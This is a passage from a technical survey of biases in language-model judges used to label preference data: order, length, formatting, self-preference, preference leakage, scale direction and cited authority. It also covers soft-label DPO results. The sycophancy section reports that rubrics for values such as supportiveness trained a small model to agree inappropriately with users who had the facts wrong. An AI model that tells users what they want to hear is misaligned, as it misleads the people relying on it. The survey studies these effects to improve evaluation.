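Soft labels scored highest on both datasets, but the *UltraFeedback* results are hard to trust. Removing only the tied pairs, 6% of the data, lowered the score by 0.47, although ties should contribute little. If chance can produce a difference that large, soft labels' 0.13-point lead over plain DPO means very little. The 0.74-point gain on SHP is more convincing. Plain DPO on SHP left the model below the 6.84 it scored before training.

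Soft labels also seemed to reduce overfitting. In the third pass over the *UltraFeedback* data, plain DPO's implicit margins rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while the model trained with soft labels kept moderate margins and improved. Lowering every label's probability by the same amount gave a score of 7.12, below plain DPO's, which suggests that the benefit depends on the differences between pairs.

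Amini and colleagues tested offsets on summarisation, using people's ratings of the summaries to set the gap. On average, the offset version won more comparisons against human-written summaries than plain DPO did.

Wang and colleagues compared offsets and scaling with the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, first as a reward model and then as a policy trained with DPO:

| Loss | RewardBench (reward model) | MT-Bench (policy) | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (policy) | Arena-Hard (policy) |
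|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8 |
| Offset | 91.5 | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9 |

Scaling improved the reward model by 1.2 points but made almost no difference to the policy. The AlpacaEval scores each have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard scores are even closer together relative to their uncertainty.

These strengths were also more reliable than a typical judge's score gaps. Three to five annotators compared most pairs, and the researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. In early experiments, the researchers instead used the difference between two separate ratings, which trained worse reward models. People often preferred one of two responses that they had rated equally helpful. A judge that scores responses one at a time also produces gaps by subtracting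 separate ratings.

On *UltraFeedback*, DPO-PRO had a higher win rate than plain DPO only when the labels were very noisy. The researchers trained a small Phi-3 model and corrupted the preference probabilities. With no corruption, plain DPO had a win rate of 43.8%, against 40.3% to 43.2% for DPO-PRO, depending on $\rho$. Plain DPO still led with a 30% chance of reversal, but DPO-PRO led by 1 to 2 points with a 60% chance. At 60%, however, the labels favour the worse response on average, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. When a reward model scored the answers instead, two of the three DPO-PRO settings beat plain DPO without corruption, though none did at 30%.

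A second experiment used a judge's real uncertainty, with no added noise. The task was to write formulas for choosing which mothers in a health programme should get a phone call from a health worker. GPT-4o-mini compared 9,500 pairs of formulas ten times each, and the probabilities came from its votes. All four DPO-PRO policies did better than plain DPO, by 1% to 6%, when measured against formulas designed by people. When GPT-4o-mini judged the results instead, two of the four did better and two did worse.

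## How does the scoring prompt itself shift the scores?

Changing the scoring prompt can change the score a judge gives the same response. Kim and colleagues tested thirteen numeric ranges and found that the choice of range affects scores. Scores can also shift with the order and names of the scores, the inclusion of a scored example, and which end of the scale means "good". Most of these effects occur only when the prompt includes a rubric, a written description of what each score means. *UltraFeedback*'s prompt for overall scores, for example, has no rubric.

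### The order and names of the scores

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a baseline prompt that describes the scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order and asks for written feedback, then a score. They tested rubric-order bias by listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and score-label bias by replacing the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). Five judges scored 5,421 responses from four benchmarks using greedy decoding. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, the largest benchmark. The last column covers a third test, described below.

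| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Most of the changed scores moved by a single point. When the list ran from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's changed scores moved by 1.2 points on average.

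Prompt changes that shift scores don't necessarily make them worse. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the usual order, 0.58 with descending order and 0.59 with random order. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.51, 0.52 and 0.48. Li and colleagues recommend descending lists or letter labels and advise against random order, but these differences are small, and GPT-4o did best with random order. Their advice to use a stronger judge has better support, at least for stability.

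### A reference answer with a score

Some prompts include a reference answer and the score it deserves. Li and colleagues noticed that a judge's scores for unrelated answers shifted after they added one example of a 4-point answer to its prompt. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produce reference answers worth 1 to 4 points, with one model writing and the other checking.

With these references in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the response a score close to the reference's. A reference with the full mark of 5 didn't have this effect. Adding one changed more scores than any other edit for four of the five judges, but it also gave some of the best agreement with human scores, probably because it shows the judge what a very good answer looks like. The researchers therefore recommend using only full-mark references, although a developer with 60,000 open-ended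 prompts would need a top answer for each one.

### Favoured places in the list

Choosing a score from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour certain positions in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated this preference from a preference for certain scores by presenting a five-score rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge that ignores the order would pick each position 20% of the time.

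The six judges favoured different positions in the list of score options. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 12% of the time and the last 31%. With the usual order from 1 to 5, GPT-OSS-20B's bias would lower scores and Gemma-3-27B's would raise them. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge used for LLM-jp-4, picked each of the two positions close to 20% of the time.

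Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its preference, and describing the scores in prose instead of a list made the preference 21% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened it by about a third.

Shuffling the list works better. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averaging scores over ten orders gave a higher correlation with human ratings than using the same order ten times, by up to 0.08. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain. The gain may come from the finer average that different orders produce rather than from removing the preference, because with greedy decoding, ten runs in one order give nearly the same whole number each time.

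The same caution applies to the more alarming finding that, with four responses per prompt, replacing scores from the usual order with averages over ten orders changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B the range was 21% to 38%, even though it showed little position bias. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation in individual scores. Ties probably contribute too, since whole-number scores often tie for first place and averages usually don't.

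A developer who shuffles the rubric should use the same orders for every response to a prompt. Otherwise the judge may score one response with an order that favours high scores and another with an order that favours low ones.

When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, each covering one judge and one criterion. Moving a criterion from its lowest-scoring position to its highest-scoring one typically raised its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 5-point scale, and by 0.8 in the most extreme case.

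### Which end of the scale means "good"

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), some of whom also tested the thirteen ranges, reversed the scale in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They told judges that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, without changing the criteria. They then converted each score $s$ back to the usual direction as $6 - s$, or $11 - s$ on a 10-point scale.

In the sky example, a judge that follows the rubric would give A a 9 on the original scale and a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 9. A judge that habitually writes 8 for any decent answer might write 8 on both scales, and the second 8 would convert to 3.

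Since judges don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the original prompt twice. They measured scale-direction bias as

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that stay the same when the judge sees the original prompt again, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that stay the same after reversal and conversion. The table shows five of the seven judges on two of the five benchmarks.

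| Judge | Summaries (1–5), repeated | Summaries, reversed | MT-Bench (1–10), repeated | MT-Bench, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 95.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 74.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 57.5% |

On summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma's agreement with itself by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by 4. The two judges had similar agreement after the reversal, but Gemma's drop was larger because it almost always repeats its judgments when the scale is unchanged. Across all judges and benchmarks, this drop ($\Delta$) was positive in 34 of 35 cases and above 2 points in 30.

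This baseline also helps interpret the rubric-order results, which had no baseline of their own. GPT-4o-mini changed 6% of its scores on BiGGen Bench when the prompt stayed the same. If GPT-4o is about as consistent, ordinary variation explains only a quarter of the changes it made when the rubric listed scores from 5 to 1.

The proposed remedy is to score each response in both directions and average the results. This raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on benchmarks of preference pairs, but it takes two calls, and a second call of any kind can break ties. The researchers therefore compared it with two calls in the usual direction and, separately, with two calls in the reversed direction. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, mixing was 2.8 points better than two ordinary calls but only 0.2 points better than two reversed ones,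 so the reversed scale alone would have given nearly the whole gain.

### Correcting for favourite numbers

A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can try to correct its number preferences directly. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the judge for random numbers and record how likely each one is. They then adjust the judge's logit for each score $y$ (its raw value before conversion to a probability):

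$$\ell'(y) = \ell(y) + \lambda\,\big[\log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)\big]$$

Here $U(y)$ is the probability $y$ would have if all scores were equally likely, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is its probability when the judge picks a random number, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. On a scale from 0 to 4, each number should come up 20% of the time. If the judge picks 4 half the time, the correction with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the weight of a 4 by 0.4.

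Across five judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average rank correlation with reference scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 on summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 on sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. On ratings of chat responses, the closest task to preference labelling, the average rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The judges' scores matched human ratings so poorly on that task that a bias toward particular numbers was probably not the main problem.

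### Compression towards the middle and the top

Compression means that a judge's scores are closer together than the quality of the responses warrants. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found compression towards the middle of the scale when models scored 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings at each level.

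GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it avoided the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to three of those 100.

Any imperfect judge will compress scores towards the middle to some extent, because an error at the end of a scale can only go inwards. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on the task. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34% of drawings and the trained model on 26%, so GPT-5 shows moderate compression beyond that effect. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, and from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, cut accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

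*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports stronger compression in essay scores. On a scale from 0 to 1000, twelve judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, narrowing the gap between the groups by 278 points. Some of this would happen with human raters too, because human scores are imperfect and the top group includes some essays that were scored too high. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a one-point difference in one rater's scores predicted only a half-point difference in another's, but the judges' scores were compressed even more than that.

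With ordinary chat responses, scores bunch near the top instead. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had twelve judges score 5,000 preference pairs. Chosen responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, but Qwen2.5-70B also gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Its scores agreed with GPT-4's preference in 39% of pairs, tied in 44% and reversed it in 17%. The paper attributes the bunching to judges scoring each response without seeing the other, but many of the responses may be good, so some of the bunching may not be bias.

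### What cancels within a pair

Suppose a judge's score is $s = a + kq$, where $q$ is the score that a well-calibrated judge would give, $a$ is a constant shift and $k$ is a compression factor below 1. For two responses, the score gap is

$$s_1 - s_2 = k\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

A constant shift in scores doesn't change the gap between two responses, but compression shrinks it. The next table applies both to the sky example, using whole-number scores and a compression factor of 0.4. Its last two columns count the pairs that pass a gap threshold of 2, first without a score floor and then with a floor of 7.

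| Judge | A | B and C | D | Pairs kept | Pairs kept with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 points stricter | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 points more lenient | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Compressed towards the middle | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Compressed towards the top | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The strict judge loses two pairs, but only because scores can't go below the bottom of the scale. The lenient judge would give A an 11, but the scale stops at 10, so A's lead over B and C shrinks to 1. Either kind of compression leaves only the pair that ranks A over D.

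A shift that moves all scores by the same amount can be large and still do little harm to preference pairs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, raising all of one judge's scores by one level increased its exact agreement with human labels from 18% to 77% on one set of conversations. On another set, the same correction lowered agreement from 61% to 43%. The size of the shift therefore depends on the kind of prompt, which is a problem for a single score floor. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that about 100 examples with reference scores were enough to correct a judge's average. This correction would help with a floor, but it wouldn't change any score gaps if it were the same for every response.

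A shift also doesn't cancel out if different judges score the two responses. The most lenient and strictest judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* differed by 219 points out of 1000 on average, about the same share of the range as LLM-jp-4's minimum gap. A difference that large could be mistaken for a real difference in quality.

Changing the rubric doesn't shift every score by the same amount either. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 changed only 24% of GPT-4o's scores. If those changes were independent across responses, the score gap would change in more than a third of pairs.

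The effect of compression depends on whether it shrinks the judge's random errors along with the true differences. In the noisy-judge model from earlier, a threshold of 2 kept 41% of pairs, and labels at a gap of exactly 2 were right 88% of the time. If compression shrinks both the true differences and the errors to 40% of their size, the same threshold keeps 4% of pairs, nearly all labelled correctly. Lowering it to 0.8 restores the original selection, provided the scores can be fractional. If only the true differences shrink, a threshold of 2 keeps 22% of pairs, and labels at a gap of exactly 2 are right 76% of the time. A lower threshold would recover more pairs, but with even less reliable labels.

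## Which features of a response does a judge over-reward?

A judge's bias toward a feature changes the score gap between two responses when only one of them has that feature, whereas raising every score by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose a judge adds one point for bulleted lists. If response B uses them and response C doesn't, B scores one point higher even when their content is equally good.

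The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench described three biases in language model judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that these judges agreed well with people but favoured responses in certain positions, longer responses and their own writing. Later studies added formatting, agreement with the user and cited authority to the list. Most of these features sometimes go with real quality, so a judge that prefers longer answers isn't necessarily biased. To establish bias, researchers have to show that the judge rewards length more than the content justifies.

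### The order of the responses

Order bias is the easiest to prove, because changing a response's position doesn't change its quality. In the swap test, the judge compares the same two responses in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where the swap changes which response the judge prefers.

If the judge gives scores or degrees of preference, the two results also show how much of the preference is for content and how much for position. Gondara and colleagues write each result as the margin $v$ in favour of the response the judge reads first. For responses A and B,

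$$v_{AB} = q + b, \qquad v_{BA} = -q + b$$

so

$$q = \frac{v_{AB} - v_{BA}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{AB} + v_{BA}}{2}$$

Here $q$ is the judge's preference for A's content and $b$ is its preference for the first position. Moving A to second place reverses the sign of $q$ but does not change $b$.

In the sky example, suppose the judge gives A a 9 and B a 6 when A comes first, but gives A a 9 and B an 8 when B comes first. Suppose also that when the judge compares B and C, it always gives an 8 to whichever comes first and a 7 to the other.

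| Pair | First response's lead | First response's lead after the swap | Content, $q$ | Position, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, then C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The judge prefers A to B by 2 points and adds 1 point to whichever response comes first. It has no other preference between B and C, so a developer who used only one order would label whichever was listed first the winner. The gap between A and B would be 3 points if the judge read A first and 1 point if it read B first, so with a gap threshold of 2, the pair would pass only in the first case.

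Both estimates are noisy for a single pair, so Gondara and colleagues averaged over 500 pairs per judge, with verdicts from −2 to 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the second position ($b = -0.33$), while Nemotron-3-Nano-30B strongly favoured the first ($b = 0.89$). When the judges compared all four responses to a prompt in listing order, Nemotron picked the first-listed response 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek picked the last-listed one 44.6% of the time. Chance would give 25% in each case.

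Another test is to show the judge the same response twice, so that any preference must come from position. Nemotron called a tie in only 42% of these comparisons, while DeepSeek did so in 96% and Qwen in nearly 100%. But DeepSeek and Qwen both favoured the second position when the responses differed, so this test can miss an order bias that appears only with different responses.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured order bias in five judges on a scale from −1 to 1, found at most 0.04, and called it negligible. But the test used identical responses, which makes the result less reassuring. When Soumik ran real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and counted any disagreement as a tie, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of them, though it may have judged some of those pairs to be ties in both orders.

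*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent test of position bias, with 21 judges that included models from early 2026. It measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. On MT-Bench the distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so the researchers also counted how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. The median judge flipped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder test of objective correctness. Earlier studies had reported 25% to 50%. Running a judge twice in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, despite having the largest bias on MT-Bench.

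The improvement doesn't hold for every task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31% of the time when the order of the responses was swapped, and the best judge did so 24% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second position both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in only one.

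Strong judges can change their choice when the order of the options is swapped, even if they are able to see the relevant difference. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation in that order correctly identified the flaw 92% of the time.

In the formula, swapping the order of the responses changes the winner whenever the position effect is larger than the difference in content. Responses sampled from a single policy are often close in quality, so these flips are probably more common in preference data than on benchmarks that compare different models.

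### Length

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. This difference is a sound measure of length bias if the two groups of pairs are equally difficult.

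Soumik controlled for quality by changing the answers directly. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but they disagreed about padding. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge preferred the padded answer minus the share on which it preferred the short one. The last column gives the same difference for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) over plain prose with the same content.

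| Judge | Padding | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, chance could easily explain the padding results for GPT-4o and Claude, but the preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are much harder to explain by chance.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including the same five, and found almost no length bias. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They conclude that the bias has shrunk since 2023, at least with the one prompt they used. I would trust Soumik's result more, small as it is, because a correlation on ordinary answers reflects both length bias and answer quality. Fuller answers are often better, so even a fair judge should show some positive correlation,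 which makes values this close to zero hard to interpret.

One objection to the claim of length bias is that longer answers win because they contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a study that split win rates into a part independent of length and a part due to the amount of information, and attributed most of long answers' advantage to information. That may be true of ordinary answers, but it can't explain a preference for padding, which adds no information.

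In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 13 LLM judges with those of developers. They scored each pair of responses on a list of criteria and estimated how heavily developers and judges weighted each one. In chats about code, judges favoured longer explanations, while developers favoured shorter ones.

### Formatting and confident style

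Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown, and the test balanced the order of the responses, so position can't explain the preference. To check whether markdown might simply be easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose it 53% of the time. The check was small, but the gap is wide, and most of these judges seem to prefer markdown far more than people do.

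A limit on length differences, like the one in LLM-jp-4, wouldn't catch this, because two answers can be the same length but formatted very differently.

The evidence on confident wording is less specific because Tripathi and colleagues' overall flip rate also covers wordiness and flattery.

### The judge's own writing

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own responses higher than they deserve. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. The obvious objection is that a strong model's answers may really be better. Newer studies deal with this in different ways:

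- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score from the score a judge gives its own response. If the judge gives itself 8 and the reference is 7, the difference is 1. Taken alone, this would also count a judge that overrates everybody.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at questions the judge itself got wrong. It compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similar model. A judge that merely finds the question too hard should make both mistakes equally often.

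Self-preference can disappear when researchers control for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated their own and each other's selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured itself most in the raw scores, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers accounted for quality and removed two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, no positive self-preference remained. When they included all ten judges and allowed the effect to vary between them, the average effect was not significant, though individual judges differed considerably.

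*Who Judges Matters* cites other studies in which judges still preferred models of their own family after adjusting for quality. So self-preference probably exists in some judges, but the recent evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a formatting bias.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after this bias and treats two models as related if one learned from the other or if both belong to the same family.

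The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 *UltraFeedback* prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the students against one another. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. Their leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right]$$

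Each fraction controls for quality by comparing the same student under two judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the score depended on how closely the judge and the generator were related:

| Relation between the judge and the data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
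| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama the score was close to zero, perhaps because those two judges have similar tastes.

When asked to identify their students' writing, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the writing did contain traces of the students' teachers. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Much of the leakage may therefore be the style bias again, with each judge favouring its own style.

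These figures come from students that imitated whole answers. When the large models only labelled pairs of existing responses and the students trained on those pairs with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. This setup is closest to judge-labelled preference data. Leakage could still affect the labels themselves if some candidate responses come from a model that learned from the judge.

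### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agreement alone doesn't prove it, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement. Its grader first decides whether the user's claim is valid, then whether the response challenges or endorses it.

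They used this method on human preference data. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A judge that closely matched Chatbot Arena voters would presumably share their preference for agreement.

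A rubric can also reward agreement without its author intending it. The researchers chose 20 values they thought likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric discouraged contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Training a small Llama model to satisfy these rubrics produced inappropriate agreement on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that prioritised the opposite values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant criterion can reward sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary judges do so.

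### Citations and claimed authority

A judge with authority bias rewards signs of expertise or evidence whether or not they support the claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) describes a test that combines true and false claims with real and invented citations. If a model is more likely to accept a false claim when it comes with an invented citation, higher quality can't explain the difference.

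It is harder to tell whether judges over-reward citations in ordinary scientific answers, because good sourcing is a real virtue. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) controls for response length and content, and still finds that four judges favoured answers with more diverse citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points of win rate. People had the same preference, but less strongly. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they were rewarding evidence they had no way to check.

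*The Silent Judge* (2025) changed only the labels attached to responses, so differences in quality couldn't explain changes in the verdicts. Judges favoured responses labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model, and both over those of unknown origin. The label "expert" had an even stronger effect on GPT-4o than "human". Judges also favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950. On one dataset, the change of date shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. A developer can avoid this bias by removing names, labels and dates that aren't part of the response.

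### Which biases affect separate scores

Order bias can occur only when the prompt contains several responses. A judge that scores one response at a time may still favour certain positions in the rubric. Every other bias described here can affect a pointwise score, because length, formatting, familiar style, flattery and citations are all visible in a single response.

Reward models give some direct evidence, since they also score responses one by one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often they scored a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, with the correct answer either concise or padded:

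| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after a correction for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

Padding helped the correct answer with DeBERTa and hurt it with the other two. Length can therefore distort scores given to answers separately in either direction, so a rule that always penalises long answers would make some models worse.

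Scoring each response separately may still weaken these biases, as it did in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment. Soumik's figures for padding and markdown come from direct comparisons, so they may overstate the effect on a judge that sees one response at a time.

### Remedies

Judging each pair in both orders is the standard remedy for order bias, but it doubles the number of calls and does nothing about the other biases. Soumik kept a verdict only if it was the same in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie. Another version added a prompt that asked for reasoning and scores on five criteria. The table shows agreement with the reference labels, in percent. LLMBar consists of pairs in which one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

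| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | Swap | Swap and reasoning | LLMBar, one order | Swap | Swap and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

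Swapping the order of the responses helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. Much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks score ties. People sometimes called a tie on MT-Bench, so an extra tie from swapping could be right, but a tie on LLMBar is always wrong. A developer building preference data would discard a tied pair, which loses a training example but doesn't add a wrong label.

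Mittal and colleagues' results illustrate that trade. On code completion, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer's choice on 56% of all pairs, but on 68% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the responses were swapped. For Llama-3.1-70B on chats about code, the figures were 28% and 67%. The 28% is so far below 50% that it suggests the all-pairs figures count a flipped verdict as an error. If so, Claude kept its verdict on about 82% of pairs and Llama on only about 42%.

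*DIAL* (2026) offers a cheaper alternative that estimates each judge's order effect and corrects for it, though it needs some human labels. It remained stable when only 5% of the comparisons were repeated with the responses in swapped order, while methods that ignored order got worse.

To reduce formatting bias, Soumik recommends converting responses to a common format before judging. Asking the judge to reason first also cut the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No prompt reduced length bias in every judge. Length-adjusted win rates, like those of AlpacaEval 2, estimate the effect of length across many comparisons and remove it. This makes a ranking of models fairer but doesn't correct the label on any particular pair.

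Li and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt and paraphrasing the answers didn't help against preference leakage. Adjusting the judge's output with a separate calibration set cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

Combining judges reduces bias most when their biases differ. In Gondara and colleagues' test, the order biases of the three judges average only 0.08, because Nemotron's bias is opposite to that of the other two. Soumik's five judges have an average padding bias of 0.18 but an average markdown bias of 0.53. Nearly all of them share the markdown bias, so a panel would do little to reduce it. Soumik also cites work in which adding more judges' perspectives made some biases stronger.

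Developers can instead train a judge to resist these biases. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this in three stages with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model first learned to follow rubrics. It then trained with DPO on pairs of judgments in which the rejected judgment was biased by a feature such as order, length or formatting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching the same verdict when it scored responses separately as when it compared them directly.

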